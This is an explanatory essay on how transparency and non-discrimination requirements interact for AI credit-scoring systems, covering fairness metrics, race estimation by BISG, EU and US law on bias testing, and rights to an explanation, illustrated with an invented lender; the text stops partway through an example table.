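# Transparency and non-discrimination as competing requirements for AI systems

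## What do transparency and non-discrimination ask of an AI system?

Governments and human-rights organisations require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and non-discriminatory, above all when the systems help decide who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. Transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses such a system, how the system works, or why it produced a particular decision. Non-discrimination means that the decisions must not wrong people because of their race, sex or another legally protected characteristic.

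Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer runs a program that extracts statistical patterns from records of past cases, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, instead of writing the decision rules by hand. The resulting model is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, that turns facts about a new person into a prediction or a score. Some organisations act on the score automatically, while others pass it to an employee who makes the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, considered many of the risks of discrimination similar in both cases, because people tend to follow a computer's advice or use it to avoid responsibility.

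### One lender, 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for personal loans. A model scores each applicant, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which might be men and women or two ethnic groups.

| | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 360 | 240 | 60% |
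| Group B | 400 | 168 | 232 | 42% |

The 18-point gap could arise without any wrongdoing by the lender, if applicants in group B carry more debt on average. It could also arise because the model marks them down for something that has little to do with repaying a loan. Applicants cannot tell which explanation is right, because each of the 232 people refused in group B sees only their own refusal.

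### Notice, disclosure and reasons

People who call for transparency may want any of three different things from this lender. Notice, the least demanding, means telling applicants that a model scores them. Disclosure of how the system works goes further and covers the data behind the model, the inputs, the weight each input carries and any test results. A reason tells an individual applicant why the lender turned them down.

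The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out similar principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). It wants organisations to foster a general understanding of AI systems, make people aware when they are dealing with one, explain in plain terms which factors led to an output, and give anyone harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it. Only the explanation of factors carries the proviso "where feasible and useful". The reason is practical, since any lender can announce that it uses a model, but even the people who built the model may be unable to explain one of its outputs.

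Applicants, operators, auditors and regulators need different information about a lending model. An applicant needs to know that a model is being used, in order to question it, and needs the reason for a refusal, in order to correct a wrong entry in a credit file or work out what to change before applying again. Most applicants would have little use for pages of technical disclosure. The operator, meaning the lender and its staff, needs to understand the model well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and needs to know the reason for each refusal in order to pass it on. An outside auditor needs the fullest disclosure, covering the model, the data and the outcomes for each group. A regulator first needs to know which firms use such models, and then needs records good enough to reconstruct a disputed decision.

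### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of people's rights on grounds including sex, race, colour, language, religion and national origin. Lawyers call such traits protected characteristics. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call "disparate treatment", means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. For example, a lender would discriminate directly if it took ten points off every woman's score.

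Indirect discrimination, called "disparate impact" in the United States, is harder to see. It occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who wants a model to identify good employees and defines them as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic jams and poor public transport will make more of them late. The model will then give them lower scores even when they do the job better, although the rule doesn't mention origin.

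*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that indirect discrimination under European human rights law depends on a rule's effect, regardless of intention. An organisation can still defend its rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are reasonably proportionate to it. The lender with approval rates of 60% and 42% would have to argue that its model predicts repayment and that the prediction justifies a gap of this size. Because courts weigh such arguments case by case, engineers have no fixed number to aim at, and researchers have proposed several rival measures to provide one.

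Leaving the protected characteristic out of the model does not prevent discrimination, because other inputs, called proxies, can carry much the same information. Postal code is the standard example. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, a postal code gives a fair guess at ethnicity, and a firm could use it to discriminate deliberately. Often, though, the discrimination is unintended. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The staff who made those earlier decisions had favoured men and applicants without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences.

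An input can look ordinary and still raise suspicion of discrimination, as a recent American case shows. Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, refinanced loans using a scorecard, a table of points whose inputs and weights people had chosen by hand. One input was the average default rate among other borrowers from the applicant's college, a figure that the US Department of Education produces. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in an *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2025) that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose out, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

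The same office also objected to the company's refusal notices. According to the office, employees who turned down an application had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out college-related inputs that counted in the score, and when the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Later the company used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to give a specific reason, the file went to an employee who could not see why the scoring model had rejected the applicant. The allegations remain unproven because Earnest denied them and paid $2.5 million to settle.

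### What accountability needs from each

Both complaints against Earnest bear on accountability, which exists when someone can make an organisation justify a system's decisions and answer for them. An applicant who receives a false reason will contest the wrong thing, and even one who receives the true reason needs a rule to appeal to.

In its 2024 explanatory report to its new treaty on AI, the Council of Europe calls accountability "inseparable" from transparency, since people who understand how a system produced a harmful result can more easily trace responsibility for it. The OECD (2024) adds traceability, meaning records of the data, processes and decisions that let someone analyse an output afterwards.

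Non-discrimination sets the standard that the decision must meet. A system can satisfy either requirement without satisfying the other. A lender that announced it refuses all women and published its formula would be transparent, but it would be breaking the law. Another lender might use a secret model that treats every group alike, but the applicants it refused could not correct mistakes in their files, and nobody outside could check that the treatment was equal.

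### Models that people can follow, and models they cannot

How much a lender can disclose or explain depends heavily on the type of model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Suppose a lender gives 40 points for two years in the same job, 35 for debts below a third of income and 25 for a year without missed payments, and approves anyone with 60 or more. An applicant with low debts, a new job and a missed payment gets 35 points, is refused, and can check the sum by hand. A short decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in approval or refusal, is just as easy to check, but a tree with a thousand questions is not. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Triangle*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, note that researchers commonly treat trees and lists of rules as interpretable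 if their size is reasonable, but that nobody has firmly defined "reasonable".

A complex model might add up the results of hundreds of decision trees, or pass the inputs through a neural network, a web of calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. The effect of a missed payment may then depend on the applicant's income, job and a dozen other things at once. Organisations accept this complexity because such models can predict very well. Engineers often call them black boxes, which can mean either that the owner keeps the model secret or that people can inspect it but can't make sense of it. Publishing the formula removes the secrecy but doesn't make the model easier to understand.

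For a complex model, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Many such methods change an applicant's details slightly, run the model again and record how the score moves. The result may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score. For example, it might attribute most of the shortfall to the applicant's debts and a little to the new job. The result may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as £2,000 less debt. Applicants can read both kinds, but either may describe the model's behaviour inaccurately.

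The Council of Europe distinguishes explainability, the capacity to give understandable reasons why a system produced an output, from interpretability, the ability to understand how the system arrives at its outputs. It also concedes that the exact path to a result is often inaccessible "even to those who design or deploy it".

### The expectation that openness exposes discrimination

Organisations that write principles for AI mostly assume that transparency and non-discrimination support each other. In the Toronto Declaration (2018), subtitled *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, human-rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now warned that opaque systems can contribute to discriminatory practices. They called on governments to provide the "maximum possible transparency" about their own use of machine learning, so that independent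 bodies can examine its impact on individuals and groups. The declaration says governments should avoid black-box systems that can't be meaningfully scrutinised, and should not use them at all in high-risk settings. It also says companies should disclose the risks of discrimination they have found, and may need to publish technical details and samples of the training data.

The OECD likewise describes its principles, including fairness and transparency, as "complementary". The Council of Europe included both in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty the European Union ratified in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty's equality provisions go beyond banning unjustified worse treatment. Countries that join also commit to measures to overcome historical inequalities, as far as their human-rights obligations permit.

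It is reasonable to assume that transparency helps people detect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a customer whom a bank's website automatically refuses. The customer cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women, yet a victim must first show such a disproportion to win a claim of indirect discrimination. Interpretable models also help people who do have access to the model because, as Ferry and colleagues report, biases are easier to detect and debate in a model that people can read.

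Two of the cases suggest that the link is weaker than the principles imply. In an experiment recounted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, researchers created simulated internet users, declared some male and some female, and found that Google showed the male profiles more advertisements for a career-coaching agency promising large salaries. They found the disparity by comparing what each group received, without looking inside the advertising system, but the system's opacity hid the cause. If the allegations are right, Earnest had the opposite difficulty, because people had chosen the scorecard's inputs and weights themselves and the company still did not check how the scores affected different groups. Publishing the invented lender's formula would not reveal the rates of 60% and 42% either, because someone would have to count the outcomes for each group.

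### Where the two requirements can collide

The two requirements are easy to reconcile if the system doesn't also have to make useful predictions. Ferry and colleagues point out that a model which gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair, in the statistical sense, and perfectly simple. A lender that refused all 1,000 applicants could explain its decisions in one line and would treat every group identically, but it would make no loans. Once the lender also wants useful predictions, the requirements can conflict at several points.

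A lender that restricts itself to a short scorecard may rule out a model with a smaller gap between the groups. Correcting a model later can also make its decisions harder to explain. Some methods transform the inputs to weaken their link with group membership, which can leave numbers that no longer mean anything to an applicant. Others adjust the decisions after scoring, so the score alone no longer explains the result.

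To draw up the table of approvals, the lender must also know who belongs to group B, but privacy or anti-discrimination law may forbid it to ask. In 2019 users and journalists complained that Apple's credit card might be giving women lower credit limits than men with similar or weaker finances. The algorithm did not use gender as an input, in order to protect privacy and promote fairness, but according to Ferry and colleagues this omission made it harder to audit the limits and correct any bias. The Toronto Declaration acknowledges part of this problem. It accepts that collecting data can help reduce discrimination, and it calls for extra protection for groups for whom such collection poses particular difficulty.

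Finally, lawmakers may put one requirement ahead of the other. They can require a lender to give every refused applicant a reason without banning indirect discrimination, or they can ban indirect discrimination but let the lender keep its model a trade secret. The Council of Europe's treaty leaves much of that choice to governments, which are to balance transparency against privacy, trade secrets and other interests within their own legal systems.

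## How is discrimination by a model measured?

To find out whether a lending model discriminates, an investigator has to compare its results for different groups. The investigator might compare how often each group gets a loan, how often the model misjudges its members, or how reliable the model's predictions about them are. A model can look equal on one of these tests and very unequal on another, and when the groups default at different rates, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to pass every test. Each test also requires a record of who belongs to which group, which many lenders don't have.

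### Equal approvals, equal errors, equal reliability

The simplest test, which researchers call statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(approved, given group A) = P(approved, given group B)

The invented lender, with approval rates of 60% and 42%, fails this test. Computing these rates does not require knowing who later repaid.

The other tests do depend on repayment. Suppose the model flags the applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses everyone with a flag. The model can then go wrong in two ways. It can flag someone who would have repaid, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all good payers to whom this happens. It can also miss someone who goes on to default, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all defaulters it misses. Equal error rates means that both match:

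P(flag, given a good payer in A) = P(flag, given a good payer in B)

P(no flag, given a defaulter in A) = P(no flag, given a defaulter in B)

Equal predictive value starts from the flag instead. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged applicants who really would default, and the test requires a flag to mean the same thing in each group:

P(default, given a flag in A) = P(default, given a flag in B)

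*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes equal predictive value from calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same risk whatever their group. A calibrated score can still fail to have equal predictive value, because one group's flagged members may score just above the threshold while the other group's score far above it.

A creditworthy applicant in group B will care about the false positive rate, which is how often the model wrongly flags creditworthy people in her group, while a loan officer deciding how seriously to take a flag will care about the predictive value. Both are hard for lenders to measure, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Our lender would have to estimate how many of the 472 applicants it turned down would have repaid, perhaps from how similar people fared with other lenders.

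### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Investigators often summarise the approval rates with an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. For the lender, it is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. The agencies that enforce American employment law adopted 0.8 as a warning threshold in 1978, and this "four-fifths rule" has since spread to other uses. The lender would have had to approve 24 more people in group B to reach 0.8.

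The four-fifths rule is easy to apply, but its fixed cut-off does not account for group size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises such cut-offs for raising false alarms in small groups and missing real disparities in large ones. If a lender approves six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67 and the lender fails, but one more approval in the second group would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes. With 100,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 49%, the ratio is 0.82 and the lender passes, although chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 11,000 loans.

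Ferrara proposes replacing the cut-off with a statistical test that accounts for the size of each group, and calculating the smallest gap that could be detected with the available data. For our lender, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about 3.2 points. The 18-point gap is more than five times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the approval ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often as the first. Ferrara points out that such measures do not separate unjustified bias from differences that legitimate inputs explain.

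### Why a model cannot pass every test

The conflict between the measures became famous through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. She then showed that, because the two groups reoffended at different rates, a score that was equally reliable for both would inevitably have unequal error rates.

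Her argument needs only a little counting, and it works for loans as well as for crime. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p would default. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N good payers gives the false positive rate:

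FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the default rate p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Suppose 20% of group A and 30% of group B would default, and the lender adopts a new model with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would default | 120 | 120 |
| Would repay | 480 | 280 |
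| Defaulters flagged | 96 | 96 |
| Good payers flagged | 24 | 24 |
| PPV | 96/120 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |
| FNR | 24/120 = 20% | 24/120 = 20% |
| FPR | 24/480 = 5% | 24/280 = 8.6% |

The model wrongly flags 24 good payers in each group, but group B has far fewer good payers, so a creditworthy applicant there is 1.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. The reoffending rates in the Florida data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so even with equal predictive value and equal miss rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The score actually missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap further.

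The lender can equalise the false positive rates, but doing so creates a different inequality. To bring group B's rate down to 5% while keeping the PPV at 80%, it would have to miss 64 of the 120 defaulters in that group. It could instead flag another 17 good payers in group A, which would make the rates roughly equal. That would not help anyone in group B, and only 70% of flags in group A would then be correct. The problem disappears only if the groups have equal default rates or the predictions are perfect.

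The identity also takes the default rates as given. If group B defaults more often because its members have had worse jobs or more expensive credit in the past, the result reflects that history, but the formula does not measure whether it is fair.

So somebody has to choose a measure, and they can't do it using statistics alone. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring or university admissions, where the law may call for proportional treatment, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Lending is arguably in between, since refusing a loan denies someone an opportunity, but a loan the borrower can't repay also does harm.

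The choice of measure matters for transparency because a selectively reported figure can be accurate and still mislead. The lender in the table could truthfully announce that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, while a campaign group could truthfully announce that the lender refuses creditworthy people in group B far more often. A useful disclosure would therefore name the measure the lender chose, give its reasons, and include the results on the measures it rejected.

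### Estimating race from a name and an address

All these calculations require a record of each applicant's group, which American lenders often lack. According to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), a methodology paper by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the law generally bars lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex. Home mortgages are the main exception. The bureau still had to check car loans and other credit for discrimination, so it estimated race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

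BISG begins with a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of the US population and gives the racial breakdown of the people who hold each name. For example, 73% of people called Smith describe themselves as non-Hispanic white. The analyst then finds the applicant's neighbourhood and looks up what share of each racial group's national population lives there. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the two:

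P(race, given surname and area) = P(race, given surname) × P(area, given race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

In a hypothetical example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to one in every 10,000 white Americans and four in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname percentages by these rates gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the applicant's estimated probability of being Black rises from 40% to 73%.

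The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) consider this often implausible, since relatives who share a name may live near each other.

The bureau tested the method on mortgage applicants, whose race it knew. Of 216,798 applications, it dropped 12%, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not on the list. Among the rest, a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race about 95% of the time. The method worked nearly as well for white and Hispanic applicants and slightly better for Asian applicants, but it was weak for Native Americans and people of more than one race. It also overestimated the Black share of applicants, at 7.5% compared with a reported 6.2%, possibly because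 mortgage applicants differ from the general population.

The measured difference between groups also depends on how an analyst uses the probabilities. Some analysts count an applicant as Hispanic only if the estimated probability is at least 80%. In the mortgage data, that rule classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. The CFPB used the probabilities directly and warned that cut-offs can make differences between groups look smaller than they are.

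### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Even a fairly accurate estimate of applicants' group membership can change whether a lender passes a discrimination test. Of the original 1,000 applicants, an estimate might put 800 in the right group and 100 members of each group in the wrong one. If the errors are unrelated to who got a loan, the people labelled B consist of 300 real members, approved at 42%, and 100 members of A, approved at 60%, for a combined rate of 46.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate for people labelled A falls to 57%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 10.5, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82, just above the 0.80 needed to pass the four-fifths rule.

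Xin and colleagues prove more generally that mislabelling shrinks the measured differences between groups when equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. Real errors are less balanced. The researchers matched the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, with average car-insurance prices by postcode, age and sex. They then estimated each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. It labelled about 81% of the voters correctly but classed nearly a third of the Black voters as white.

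Black voters faced insurance prices that averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters' when the researchers used the race voters had reported, but $3.42 more when they used estimated race. Misclassifying voters' race would by itself have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was too small, at $3.32 instead of $3.55. These errors probably arose because both insurance prices and the method for estimating race depend on where people live. The method's mistakes were concentrated in particular kinds of neighbourhood, and they remained linked to price after the researchers controlled for local income, poverty and unemployment.

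Lending data show large errors too. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a comparison using small-business loan applications to the online marketplace Lendio from 2017 to 2019. BISG put the approval gap at 1.4 percentage points, while a method that estimated race from images put it at 2.3. Both figures are estimates, so the true gap is uncertain. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that BISG mislabels about 15% of Florida voters and often classifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white.

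Statisticians can correct some of this error. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) presents a method that reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The method assumes that a surname has no link to the outcome once one accounts for race, address and other known facts. This assumption seems reasonable for many automated scores, but it would fail if a loan officer reacted to the name itself.

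These errors have had consequences for enforcement. The CFPB relied on estimated race in its 2013 case against Ally Bank, a car lender, and in several later cases, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties of that size. Xin and colleagues caution regulators against treating estimated race as equivalent to actual race, though they do not argue for abandoning estimates. To disclose its adverse impact ratio honestly, the lender would have to say that the groups were estimated and how accurate the estimates were.

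### What European law allows

European law instead permits some organisations to use the real data under strict conditions. EU data protection law in principle prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender faces fewer obstacles in comparing men with women than in comparing ethnic groups.

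The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or put them on the market under their own name. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. A provider of a high-risk system may now use sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

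- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security protects it, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
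- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The article's second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Our lender would come under the first paragraph, as a provider, if it built its own credit model, and under the second if it bought the model from a supplier.

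The same six conditions apply in both cases, but the purpose differs. Providers of high-risk systems use the data to carry out the Act's duty to look for bias and correct it. Lawmakers have postponed that duty, but the permission to use the data already applies. To use the data, everyone else must point to possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a allows this second group, which includes a lender that bought its model, to test for bias with data on ethnicity, but does not require them to.

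The conditions protect applicants' privacy but make outside scrutiny harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the lender from giving the data to an independent auditor. Once the data is deleted, nobody can rerun the same test on the same people. The article also does not oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, so a lender that has never asked still needs to persuade them to answer.

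*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported a wider exception in principle, accepting that undetected bias could pose a greater risk to people than the processing needed to find it. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" standard, which the European Commission's draft had lowered to "necessary". They also asked lawmakers to restrict the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where bias could do serious harm, to give examples, and to clarify whether organisations would be required to test or only permitted to.

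Lawmakers addressed much of this. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the threshold of strict necessity. The final text names the harms that justify the processing and states that the second paragraph creates no duty. The preamble gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences as one example.

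### Who decides what counts as fair in the European standard

Article 4a lets a lender collect the missing column but doesn't specify which measure to compute from it. A technical standard, prEN 18283, is likely to do that. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting it. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but if the EU formally adopts one, authorities presume that companies that follow it comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. This gives most companies a strong incentive to follow it.

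The draft leaves the choice of measure to the provider. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft acknowledges no system can do best on every measure at once. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they must choose a measure, justify it and set the error they will tolerate before they run any tests. Otherwise, a lender could look at its results first and pick whichever measure made its system look fairest. The burden is on the provider to show that the system is acceptable.

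Even so, the provider has a great deal of discretion over what counts as bias. The catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body, for *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) says the draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. A company might not regard a disparity as unwanted. Napolitano recounts an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that in France Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Facebook's owner, Meta, had argued that its system simply tries to reach the people most interested in each advertisement, but the French equality regulator found this discriminatory.

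Applicants would not learn which measure the lender had chosen. Under the draft, the provider records its choices in a "bias profile", part of the technical documentation that authorities can see but the public cannot. Napolitano objects that people cannot contest a threshold they don't know about, and that most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment assess their own compliance without an outside audit. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has made a similar complaint about the drafting process, asking the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

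The draft standard opened for public comment only in October 2026, so it can still change. It currently requires providers to test their data and their system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A lender whose model produces scores that look balanced could therefore meet the standard without checking which applicants its loan officers then refused.

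## Why is explaining a decision harder than promising an explanation?

An approval rate describes how a lender treats a group, but not why it refused a particular applicant. Laws in Europe and the United States also entitle her to an explanation of the refusal. The lender may find this hard to provide because a complex model produces a score without reasons. To write a reason, the lender must decide what the reason claims, whom to compare the applicant with, and how to divide responsibility for the refusal between two facts that count against her only in combination. Different choices lead to different reasons, even when everyone agrees on the model's numbers.

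### What European law promises

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK, a customer, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so.

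CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert said it would have to supply CK's personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the explanation, the agency would also have to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court feared that without such a check a company could give false information. It had reason to be suspicious because the information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment that lost her the contract had rated her uncreditworthy.

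The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For a credit profile, the judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency had produced two conflicting results, it would also have to explain the difference.

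The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. A judge may therefore be able to compare the agency's account with its formula even when CK cannot.

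*A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that the ruling excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. Few people would go through that procedure over a €10 phone contract. The missing technical detail matters less to most customers, who would have little use for a formula and a table of intervals.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts a 2023 ruling by the same court that an outside agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Górski, Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold and applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes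 the decision. The consumer can then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski complains that nobody has defined "logic", "significance" or "effects". A lender might read them as requiring anything from saying that it used AI to disclosing the full formula.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from deployers of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, and Górski concludes that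 people refused credit must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

Article 86 would then matter more to people whom a high-risk system had turned down, for example for a job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects it to have practical effect only from 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules for these systems begin to apply. The *Enlightenment 4.0* business manual (2025), published on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, points out that the article also gives companies no detailed instructions about what information to provide.

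### What American lenders must put in a notice

The American duty is older and more specific. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out what this involves. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It does not have to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant.

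Congress had two main purposes. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state the basis of their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so they could improve their applications or correct errors. A false notice defeats both purposes, since a lender could, for example, give a harmless reason to hide a decision based on race.

The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but its 2026 changes to the credit rules left the duty in place.

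India's central bank requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing a loan in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses this rule to show why explaining a decision is difficult in practice. If a bank's model combines several hundred decision trees, the bank can't read the reasons off a list of weights. It could name the input that an approximate method rates as most important, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or have a loan officer write a reason afterwards. The applicant might get a different reason from each method.

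### What a reason claims

Suppose our invented lender refuses an applicant because of high credit utilisation, meaning that she has borrowed most of what her credit cards allow. She might take this to mean that her utilisation was enough by itself to get her refused, that she would have got the loan if it had been lower, or only that it contributed more to her bad score than most other facts did.

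Whether a problem was enough to justify refusing a loan is a separate question from whether fixing it would get the loan approved. If an applicant has two problems, each bad enough for a refusal, the lender can truthfully say that either one was enough by itself. The applicant would still be wrong to think that fixing that one problem would get her the loan.

A lender can also confuse the factors that weigh most in a model overall with the factors that decided one case. Górski imagines a model that gives income half of the total weight, but one applicant is refused because of her credit history. Telling her the overall weights would describe the system accurately but mislead her about why she was refused. Before the 2025 judgment, some courts had accepted such general information. A Dutch appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights, and an Austrian court took a similar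 view.

### Choosing a reference applicant

An explanation such as "Your debts are too high" depends on what the debts are compared with. Most explanation methods compare the applicant with a reference, which may be a real person, an average or an invented profile. The choice of reference can change which reason comes first, even with a very simple model.

Suppose a lender calculates a risk score by taking an applicant's debts as a percentage of income, dividing by ten, and subtracting half the number of years in their current job. It refuses anyone who scores above 1.

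| | Debts (% of income) | Years in job | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| Typical approved applicant | 20 | 8 | −2 |
| Applicant who only just passed | 25 | 3 | 1 |

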